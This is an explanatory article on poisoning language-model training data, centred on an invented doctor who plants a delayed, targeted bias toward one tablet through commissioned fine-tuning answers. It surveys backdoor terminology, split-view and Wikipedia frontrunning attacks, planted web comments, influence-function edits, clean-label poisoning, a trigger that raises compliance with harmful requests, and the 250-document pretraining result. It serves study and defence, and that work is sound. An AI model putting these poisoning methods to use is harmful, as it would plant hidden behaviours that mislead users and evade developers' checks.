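# Tampering with AI Training Data by Outside Curators: Targeted, Persistent and Delayed Effects

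## What is model curation, and what counts as interference with it?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Programmers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. They don't write the rules it follows, so the information it can give and the way it tends to answer depend on the training examples. People choose and clean those examples and, for the later stages of training, write many of them from scratch. Developers do part of this work in-house and buy part of it from outside. A person who supplies training data can therefore influence a model without access to the model itself.

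Model curation here means selecting, cleaning, labelling, writing, ranking and weighting the data that shape a model. The term is not standard, and most of the literature uses "data curation" instead. For example, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists "data collection and curation" as the first of eight stages at which a language model system can go wrong. That phrase tends to suggest sifting a large body of text before training starts, while model curation also includes writing sample answers or judging between two answers much later on. A curator can also be a program. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an AI agent searches a public repository for datasets, inspects the entries, chooses which to keep, trains a model on them and revises its selection principles for the next round. An outside curator is a person or firm,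 such as a lone contractor or a large data vendor, that does part of this work but is not employed by the developer.

An invented example helps distinguish the definitions. Two hay-fever tablets, A and B, work equally well. A developer wants its model to give better medical answers, so it hires a doctor through a data vendor to write sample answers. The doctor wants patients over 65 to take tablet A. In 300 of her answers, the patient is over 65 and has hay fever, and she recommends A each time, giving a plausible reason. Her other answers are even-handed.

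### The path of one item

Commercial developers disclose their training data only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to follow a single item of training data from start to finish. The example used here is a health service's web page that compares tablets A and B.

**Collection.** A crawler, a program that copies web pages, picks up the page. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents in 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. At this stage, curators choose the sources, the sites to exclude and the cut-off date. Besides web pages, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists licensed collections, private datasets from third parties, printed texts, users' conversations and text from other AI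 models. The total is more than ten trillion tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text.

**Filtering.** This step removes most pages. The Olmo team's rules threw out spam and adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and boilerplate reduced the number to 9.7 billion. A small program then gave each remaining document a quality score based on how closely it resembled examples of good text. The score depends on human judgement because the team chose those examples, mainly chatbot exchanges and plain-language explanations, and used ordinary web text as the contrast.

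The score matters because it helped determine how often each page was used. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then decided how often to repeat each part. One weighting curve, which they give as an illustration, drops the bottom 40% of the data and includes the top 5% seven times. Under that curve, the page about hay-fever tablets might be left out or included seven times.

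**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. By this stage, the curators have already made most of their decisions in choosing the data mixture, although the Olmo 3 team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of more selective material on subjects such as mathematics and code, and after that on long documents.

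**Supervised fine-tuning.** A pretrained model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The doctor may reuse the web page here by reading it, writing a question that a patient might ask, and writing the answer. She decides which patients appear, what counts as a good answer and which tablet it names. Olmo 3's published collection for this stage holds about 2.15 million examples, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), which used it to train a model. Developers routinely add much smaller batches to such collections. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) merged about 2,800 written answers and 5,400 comparisons into an existing pipeline, so a few hundred medical answers would not look odd.

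**Preference data** records which of two or more answers a curator judges better. For example, a curator compares two replies to the same hay-fever question and marks the better one, and training pushes the model towards replies like it. Making this choice is a form of curation, even though the curator writes nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

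**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Such a program could check how many tablets a patient needs for 30 days, but not which of two options is wiser when both work. Curators pick the problems and write the checks. For questions without a checkable answer, they decide what earns a reward.

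**Evaluation.** Before release, the developer tests the model on questions kept out of training. Curators choose these questions, so they also determine what goes untested. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house and gave some versions of the model to external evaluators.

**Release.** The developer decides who gets the model and with which safeguards. Conversations with the released model may be used to train later models if users allow it. Some teams, such as the Olmo team, also publish their datasets, which anyone can then reuse.

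The names and details of the stages vary between developers, but this order is common. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open model trained in the same sequence, with pretraining followed by fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning means adding, altering or removing training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A poisoned example is a training item added or altered for that purpose, and the doctor has written 300 of them. She could also have poisoned the data without writing anything misleading, by leaving out every question for which B was the natural answer. Such deletion is understudied, according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), who found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all published work inserts or substitutes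 material.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, sets it off. Early experiments on language models used an odd word or string of characters as the trigger. Later ones used broader features, such as a style of sentence or a subject of conversation, and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes attacks in which a whole situation activates the behaviour, with no special phrase. In the doctor's case, the trigger is a question about hay fever in someone over 65.

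Not everyone would call that a backdoor. The US standards agency NIST publishes a widely used glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It reserves "backdoor poisoning" for attacks triggered by a particular pattern in the input and uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the output on a small number of chosen cases. Fendley and colleagues use "identity trigger" for cases where the attacker leaves the input unmodified and the ordinary question is enough to trigger the attack. Their review found that other terms vary too. For example, "stealthiness" meant difficulty of detection in one paper and a small quantity of poisoned data in another.

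Experiments often report a poison rate, which is poisoned data as a share of all training data. The rate depends heavily on which training data is counted. The doctor's 300 answers would make up about 0.014% of a fine-tuning collection the size of Olmo 3's, or one example in roughly 7,200. At 400 tokens each, they would total 120,000 tokens, or about 0.000002% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes planting a backdoor in a model of 13 billion weights with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

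The attack success rate is the share of tests with the trigger present in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears:

*attack success rate = triggered tests that show the behaviour ÷ all triggered tests*

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions about hay fever in people over 65 and the model recommends A in 170 of them, or 85%. An untouched model might recommend A half the time, since the tablets are equally good, in which case the doctor's effect would be 35 percentage points. Subtracting this baseline matters a great deal when measuring a slight lean in advice, but makes little difference for a behaviour that an ordinary model never shows, such as switching language in mid-answer.

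### Error, weight tampering and prompt injection

A second doctor might take the same job with no agenda. He trained at a hospital that stocks only tablet A, and out of habit his answers favour A for older patients. His file could match the first doctor's word for word, and the model would learn the same preference for A from it. His contribution is biased but not poisoned, because the definition of poisoning depends on intent. For the same reason, a tired contractor who misreads a dosage table, or pastes in careless answers to finish sooner, is not poisoning the data. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude from their subject flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

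The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply in practice. A developer who finds 300 answers that lean towards A can fix the data without knowing whether anyone skewed it on purpose. Showing intent would take evidence from outside the dataset, such as messages or a payment. Some precautions work against both accidental and deliberate problems. Natanzi and Tang list biased sources, low-quality data and malicious documents together as weaknesses of the same stage. One defence they propose is provenance, a record of where each data item came from and who changed it.

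Altering the model's weights directly is a different kind of interference. Someone with write access to the weights file can change the model's behaviour without supplying any training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and point to the risk for companies that build on third-party models. Fendley and colleagues use the term slightly differently, counting any tampering with the training procedure as model poisoning. The resulting model may behave just as a data-poisoned one would, but the attacker needs a different kind of access. The hired doctor has no access to the weights and depends on the developer's own training run to carry her preference into the model, so she cannot be sure that the model will learn it.

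In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the model itself is unchanged. This can work because the assistant receives the material in the same stream of text as its instructions. For example, somebody might hide a line on the health service's page telling any AI system that reads it to recommend tablet A. The assistant may obey while the page is in front of it, but it will answer normally in the next conversation unless the application has stored the text in a memory that it consults again. The planted text has to be present each time it takes effect, whereas the doctor's answers are needed only during training.

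The same text can fall into both categories. An assistant may read a doctored page today, and a crawler may collect that page for next year's training data. For similar reasons, Natanzi and Tang don't treat the categories as mutually exclusive. They also use "poisoning" for tampering with the documents, memories and tool descriptions that a finished model uses. Here, "data poisoning" means tampering with training data only.

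### Targeted, persistent and delayed

A targeted change alters one behaviour and leaves ordinary performance as it was. By contrast, a developer would soon notice an attack that made the model worse at everything. To see how narrow a change is, researchers measure more than the attack success rate. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained open model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured how often it switched when the trigger was present, how often it stayed in English with no trigger, and how often it stayed in English when given something similar to the trigger. In the poisoned models for which they reported all three measures, the backdoor worked and the other two rates stayed high. To check the doctor's work in the same way, one could ask the model about a patient of 60, or a patient of 70 with a cold. If the model leans towards A there as well,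 the change has spread beyond its target.

Persistence means that the altered behaviour survives later training on clean data. The doctor's batch is unlikely to be the last thing the model learns from, since preference training and reinforcement learning usually follow, and the developer may update the model again after release. The behaviour may survive only partly. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language switch slowly became less reliable, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Other results suggest that the effects can last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which behaviour planted during pretraining survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

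A delayed effect stays hidden until it is triggered by a later input, a training step, an event in the world or a new model generation. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, calls this dormant poisoning and is mainly concerned with manipulation that lies inactive until a crisis, but describes the poisoning of language models in actual use as still largely theoretical. There is little evidence about hired experts in particular. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could possibly infiltrate a developer's external contractors, but that the practical feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning public web pages.

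The doctor's scheme, as described so far, takes effect as soon as the model is released. Anyone who asks about hay fever in a person over 65 is likely to hear about tablet A. A tester who happened to compare the model's advice across age groups could have caught this before release.

In a delayed version, the maker of tablet A has announced a once-weekly form that is not yet on sale. The doctor writes her 300 answers so that they favour A only when an older patient's question mentions a once-weekly tablet. In all her other answers, including those about older patients, she treats A and B alike. The testers have no reason to ask about an unavailable product, so the same comparison across age groups shows no bias and the developer releases the model. Eight months later the new tablet reaches pharmacies and patients start to mention it. The model then starts to recommend A to the older ones,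 though the model itself has not changed that day. If the developer ran two more rounds of training in the meantime, the preference for A must have survived both.

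## Why is curation a critical stage for an attacker?

The argument that curation is a critical stage for an attacker rests on several claims, some stronger than others. Curators decide what a model learns from, and people at later stages tend to trust data that has passed the curators' checks. One curated set can be used to train many models. The set is often too large or too specialised for anyone to read in full. After training, the attacker no longer needs the altered item to exist.

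### How well the argument holds

Whoever sets the filters for pretraining data has a lot of influence because so little of the web gets through. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a standard set of filters kept 2.1% of the text in a sample of Common Crawl, and a looser set kept 13%. This influence may not last. In the same experiments, models with at least 330 million weights eventually predicted text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. If developers with enough computing power stop filtering, the influence will shrink. That would make little difference to post-training, where somebody still has to write or choose the examples.

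The evidence on trust comes mostly from accidental contamination. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 popular post-training datasets and work out which earlier datasets each one drew on. They found 430 datasets joined by 971 links. Questions from public benchmarks, which should stay out of training, had spread along these links into 19 of the 83. One dataset contained about 38% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark, none of which the dataset's makers had added themselves. A poisoned example could spread in the same way.

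Reuse is uneven, however. One set of competition mathematics problems was a direct source for 19 other datasets, while the average dataset was a direct source for only one or two. A dataset that a developer buys and keeps private may reach only that developer's models, but the damage can still spread because other people build on finished models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued in May with American, British and New Zealand agencies, warns that inaccurate material can compromise both the models trained on it and any later models built on them.

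Pretraining data is hard to check because there is so much of it. At one second per document, a person would need more than 300 years to get through the 9.7 billion web documents that Ettinger and colleagues had left after removing duplicates. A small team could read a few thousand expert answers in a week or two, but they would need expertise to judge them, and handing the job to a language model doesn't necessarily solve that problem. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three researchers look for errors in 322 samples of deliberately faulty text and code. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.92. Six language models were given the same instructions, and their agreement with the researchers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The hay-fever doctor's answers would be even harder to catch,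 since no single one contains a mistake.

The last claim, that the altered item need not remain, is true of the public source, because deleting a web page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers, generates a new response to every request, so investigators can't find its output by searching for copies. But a developer who keeps the exact data used in training still has the evidence. The Australian guidance recommends keeping this data in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes.

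### The gap between checking and using

A curator checks data some time before anyone trains on it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduces two ways to exploit that delay. Its measurements are now out of date, and several of the datasets it studied have since added protections.

**Split-view poisoning** works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. Large image collections often take this form because storing and sharing the pictures themselves would be expensive and might break copyright law. The maintainer publishes each address with a caption, and every user downloads the pictures separately. An attacker changes what is at an address after the maintainer has indexed it, so the user receives something the maintainer never saw. The attacker doesn't need to hack anything, because domain names lapse when their owners stop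 paying and anyone can then buy them.

Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten image datasets from two locations, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether it was for sale. Expired domains hosted between 0.29% of the images in one recent dataset and 6.48% in the oldest. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year, and between 0.02% and 0.79% for $1,000. The team also bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

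The researchers tested whether such a small share could matter by altering 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million and training a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack. In the two datasets they searched, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator serving adverts.

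**Frontrunning** suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia. At the time of the study, these began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied. Even if volunteers removed the edit an hour later, it would remain in the snapshot.

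An attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot process reaches it, so that the edit is captured before anyone reverts it. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the process would reach an article. They also found that roughly a third of corrections to past vandalism took more than an hour. From these results, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

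Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. The maintainer can counter split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Six of the datasets adopted this, but harmless edits such as resizing also change the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by holding each snapshot back and applying later corrections before releasing it. The team estimates that volunteers undo half of the vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, counting only vandalism that they eventually catch.

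### Planting text in web comments

Split-view poisoning and frontrunning both depend on knowing what a dataset will include. A July 2026 study dropped that condition. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments automatically across ordinary websites and hopes that some end up in training data. Their method for estimating the odds, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

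*chance of inclusion = chance that a page takes comments × chance that the comment appears in the extracted text × chance that the page passes the filters*

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short planted questions and answers, and converted the pages to plain text. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they put the results through the filters used for Olmo 3's training data. The table shows rounded counts for a million pages at each step, calculated from the study's percentages.

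| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality score | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of pages make it through curation. The general rules remove the most pages, and deduplication made no difference. The filters assess whole pages, so whether a comment is kept depends mainly on the page around it. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant.

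They point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of the same training data, which is 0.067%. That comparison assumes the attacker comments on every eligible page in the archive. A more realistic target is 250 documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. At a rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to reach that target. Skipping pages without comments would reduce that number to roughly 6,300, provided that the crawler visited them all.

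Even so, the estimate is probably too favorable to the attacker. It counts every page with comments as open to attack, although fewer than a quarter of such pages accept posts from people without an account. Graf and colleagues, for good reason, didn't post anything on live websites, and they tested only one set of filters.

Whether content survives curation also depends on what kind it is. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, strings of random characters survived in about 1% of documents, while plainly worded claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. Adverts were useless to an attacker because their content loads separately from the page and never appears in the extracted text.

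Even if an attacker gets text into the training data, it may not change the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on data containing claims that favoured one company over its rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the gap to 2.6 percentage points.

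### The case against the web attacker

An outsider who plants text on the web therefore loses most of it before training and can't tell which items got through. Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain and of "tarpits", which trap AI crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. Far fewer seem to reach training data. Of the 36 pages that two 2025 crawls had captured from one tarpit, Zhang and colleagues found only one in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset.

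The filters don't reliably spot bad content, though. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they audited, yet 93.6% of its code passed a standard set of code filters, almost the same as the 95.0% for ordinary code from public repositories. Whether nonsense text passed depended largely on its format. In one test, 91.9% of pages passed FineWeb's filters when their paragraphs ended in a full stop, and 16.4% when they didn't. So an attacker who writes tidy, ordinary-looking text is much more likely to get it through the filters than the low overall survival rates suggest. That attacker would also benefit if developers adopted the idea of training on unfiltered text.

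Diluting a few bad documents among billions of good ones offers less protection than it once seemed to, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed. In its announcement of that result, Anthropic argued that an attacker's main difficulty had always been getting any chosen item into the training data at all, rather than getting in enough of them.

### Why a paid curator has an easier route

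A hired expert can largely skip this part. If a stranger tried to promote tablet A by commenting under health articles, only about 4% of the comments on suitable pages would reach the training data, based on Graf and colleagues' figures. The doctor sends her answers to a vendor, which passes them to a developer that has paid for them and intends to use them. She doesn't have to guess which pages a crawler will visit or get past spam filters.

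The doctor also controls more of each example, because she writes both the question and the answer and can decide exactly which patients go with which tablet. The split-view attacker could replace a picture but not its caption, and the commenter adds a few dozen words to somebody else's page. The doctor's answers also enter training later, as part of the fine-tuning data. The planted comments in Graf and colleagues' experiment came before fine-tuning, and clean fine-tuning removed most of their effect.

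The remedies for split-view poisoning and frontrunning wouldn't stop the doctor. Carlini and colleagues designed them assuming that maintainers and curators are honest, and acknowledged that an insider could poison the dataset's index. A hash taken from her file would prove only that nobody had changed it since she handed it in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) likewise says in its guidance on AI supply chains that such checks compare data with its source and miss anything altered before publication. It advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data before letting it into their systems.

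The doctor does face some obstacles that the stranger avoids. Somebody has to hire her, and the vendor knows who she is. A second doctor could read all of her few hundred answers, and the developer may reject some or drop the whole batch. Graf and colleagues measured how often comments survive checks, but nobody has done the same for commissioned work, so her advantage is an inference from how the work is organised. That advantage depends heavily on how closely the developer reviews what it buys.

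## How does a small change to the data become a targeted change in the model?

Suppose the doctor's 300 answers have reached the training data intact. For the attack to work, training must turn them into a preference for tablet A that appears only with older hay-fever patients. Ordinary training can do this without further help from the attacker, and the mathematics of how models learn explains why.

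### The attacker's problem

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. An attacker with a narrow target cares about two losses, one on the chosen behaviour and one on everything else. The problem is to

*choose D′ to make T(θ(D′)) as small as possible, while changes(D, D′) ≤ k and C(θ(D′)) ≤ C(θ(D)) + τ*

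| Symbol | Meaning | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| D | The training data without tampering | The collection with 300 honest answers from her |
| D′ | The training data after tampering | The same collection with the answers she wrote |
| k | The largest number of items the attacker can change | 300 |
| θ(D′) | The weights that training on D′ produces | The finished model |
| T | Loss on the target behaviour | Low if the model names A to older patients |
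| C | Loss on ordinary data | Low if the model answers everything else well |
| τ | The largest rise in C that nobody would notice | Set by how closely the developer tests |

Published definitions differ in detail. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, require the trigger to work with at least a chosen probability and limit the model's errors on clean data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who wants the model to make an error on one particular test case.

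Solving the problem exactly would mean training a new model for every possible D′, which is infeasible for a large language model. Most attackers don't need an exact solution. Like the doctor, they write examples of the behaviour they want and rely on the model to learn it during training.

### Why a rare condition is cheap to learn

Each training step computes a gradient, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The gradient for a group of examples is the sum of their separate gradients, so clean and poisoned examples both affect the update. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) writes the loss of a backdoored model as a clean term plus a backdoor term. Training can lower both terms at once if the model behaves normally without the trigger and follows the attacker's examples when the trigger is present.

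A toy model with just two adjustable numbers shows how this works. It answers only hay-fever questions:

*score for tablet A = b + w × x*

Here x is 1 if the patient is over 65 and 0 otherwise. The number b is a general leaning towards A, and w is an extra leaning for older patients. A standard formula turns the score into a probability p of recommending A, with a score of zero giving 50%. If y is 1 when a training answer names A and 0 when it names B, the gradients are:

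*gradient for b = sum of (p − y)*

*gradient for w = sum of (p − y) × x*

Answers about younger patients have x = 0, so they add nothing to the second sum, however many there are. Nothing therefore offsets the increase in w from the doctor's 300 answers. Those 300 answers also raise b at first, but the even-handed answers about younger patients bring it back to zero, and the model ends up favouring A for older patients only.

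The main thing that can stop her is clean data about the same patients. Suppose other contributors have written m answers about older people with hay fever, half of them naming A and half B. Training then settles at:

*p = (300 + m/2) ÷ (300 + m)*

With no competing answers, p approaches 100%. With 300, it is 75%, and with 3,000, about 55%.

A real network has no separate weight for patients over 65. Its weights are shared between many subjects, so a change made for one tends to disturb others, and clean data resists that. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a formula for the outcome when the loss is smooth and the clean model has settled at its minimum:

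*shift in weights ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g*

In the formula, ε is the poison rate, g is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean data, and H is the curvature, meaning how sharply the clean loss rises when the weights move in each direction. The formula uses the inverse of H, so the weights move furthest in the directions where the clean loss rises least. The rise in clean loss is proportional to ε², so cutting the poison rate tenfold cuts that rise a hundredfold.

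This is only a guide. When Halder and colleagues corrupted random parts of the pretraining data in real runs, at higher rates than a backdoor needs, the loss of quality grew as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with the model's size and training time. They measured general quality and did not test whether any attack succeeded.

A simpler bound applies when the backdoor does exactly what the attacker intended and nothing more. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which studies models that classify molecules, proves that the extra error on clean data is at most the share of clean cases that contain the trigger and have a correct answer other than the attacker's chosen one. If one test question in 10,000 concerned hay fever in an older person, the doctor could lower the model's test score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

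Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to make a targeted change in certain simple networks. The example has to point in a direction in which the clean data hardly varies. If the clean data doesn't vary in that direction at all, a poisoned linear model gives the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one. But the example may have to be enormous compared with ordinary ones, and the size that guarantees success grows with the training set. Someone writing text has no obvious way to make one example thousands of times larger than the rest.

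### Influence functions and edited documents

The attacker may want to avoid showing the target behaviour in the data at all. Influence functions offer a way to do this in principle. They estimate how one training item affects a finished model without retraining it, and researchers mostly use them to trace a model's output back to the data behind it. Let f be some quantity of interest, such as the probability that the model recommends tablet A. The influence of a training item z is:

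*influence of z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)*

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on item z, and the minus sign turns it into the direction in which training on z moves the weights. H⁻¹, the inverse curvature, enlarges that movement in directions where the rest of the data barely constrains the weights. ∇f(θ)ᵀ measures how much this adjusted movement raises f. If the result is positive, giving z more weight in training would make the model more likely to recommend A.

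For a model with a billion weights, H would be a table with a billion rows and a billion columns. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes the original method as too computationally demanding for large language models and points to newer methods, including one that compares the gradients of documents and questions.

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, use the same mathematics in reverse. They start with a behaviour and calculate how to edit existing training items to produce it. For a small edit δ to item z in a dataset of n items:

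*change in weights ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇z∇θL(z, θ)] δ*

The expression in brackets measures how the item's gradient changes as the item changes. The attacker looks for the edit below a size limit that moves f furthest. Finding this edit requires full access to a model similar to the one under attack, but not necessarily to that model itself.

The method worked best on images. Rosser and colleagues trained a small network to sort 45,000 pictures into ten classes, such as cars and ships. For each of 200 test pictures and each of the ten classes, they made subtle edits to 100 training pictures and repeated the last of ten passes through the data. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average. The target became the model's first choice in 37% of experiments, up from 10%. The starting figure was 10% because one of the ten targets was always the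 model's existing answer. In the other 1,800 experiments, the edits changed the answer to the target 547 times, or about 30%.

Random edits of the same size did almost nothing. Adding 100 mislabelled copies of the test picture generally worked better than the targeted edits, but anyone looking through the data would spot the copies. The effect of the targeted edits shrank when the team repeated more of the training, and it carried over only weakly to a network of a different design.

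Results for language were much weaker. The team trained a model of 8 million weights on children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They edited 100 stories, changing about 19 tokens in each, and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The chosen animal's probability rose more than the other animals' did, but the model's first choice changed at only about 0.1% of positions. The edits weren't subtle either, and the example that Rosser and colleagues print is full of stray words. They conclude that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or post-training.

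### When every poisoned example is correct

*Infusion* edited images without changing their labels, so a car was still labeled "car". This is clean-label poisoning, where each item looks correct by itself. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker attaches a wrong label or answer. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes a drawback of this method: anyone who inspects the item closely can see the mistake.

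Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out an early method. They wanted a classifier to mistake one particular picture, say of a fish, for a dog. They took an ordinary picture of a dog and adjusted it until the network's internal description of it resembled that of the fish:

*poisoned picture = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²*

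In this formula, f(x) is the network's internal description of picture x, t is the target fish and b is the original dog. The first term brings the altered picture's description close to the fish's. The second term keeps the picture looking like the dog, and β sets the weight of that term. A person correctly labels the result "dog". Training the network on that label shifts its boundary between dogs and fish, and the target fish can end up on the dog side.

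One poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. But Shafahi and colleagues had retrained only the network's last layer, whose 2,048 weights outnumbered the 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly. When they retrained all the layers of another network, it learned to distinguish the poisoned picture from the target, and one poisoned picture was no longer enough. They then needed about 50, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target, and succeeded up to 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later reported complete success with about 25 poisoned pictures in 50,000, or 0.05%, when the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network.

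Text is harder to alter subtly than images, because changing a few words can change the meaning. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* says the main difficulty is fitting a trigger into a sentence without distorting it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) avoids part of this problem with a related method. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful requests and pairs each request with only a word of agreement, so the data contains no harmful answers. After roughly 50 such examples, the model's compliance rose sharply, to as much as 80%.

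The doctor can avoid these difficulties because her question has two good answers. The bias exists only in the pattern across all 300.

### The 250-document result

Earlier work usually expressed the number of poisoned items an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed percentage would mean more poisoned documents, and the largest models would be the hardest to attack. Souly and colleagues tested this in the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning as of October 2025.

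They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they made separate versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They trained each version three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

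A poisoned document began as ordinary text, then contained the trigger, then continued as random tokens. The intended behaviour was equally crude: on seeing the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity:

*perplexity = exp(average of −log p), where p is the probability of each token*

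A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

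The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

*420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%*

For the smallest model, at the standard amount of data, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The poison rate differed by a factor of more than 20, but the outcome differed little. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

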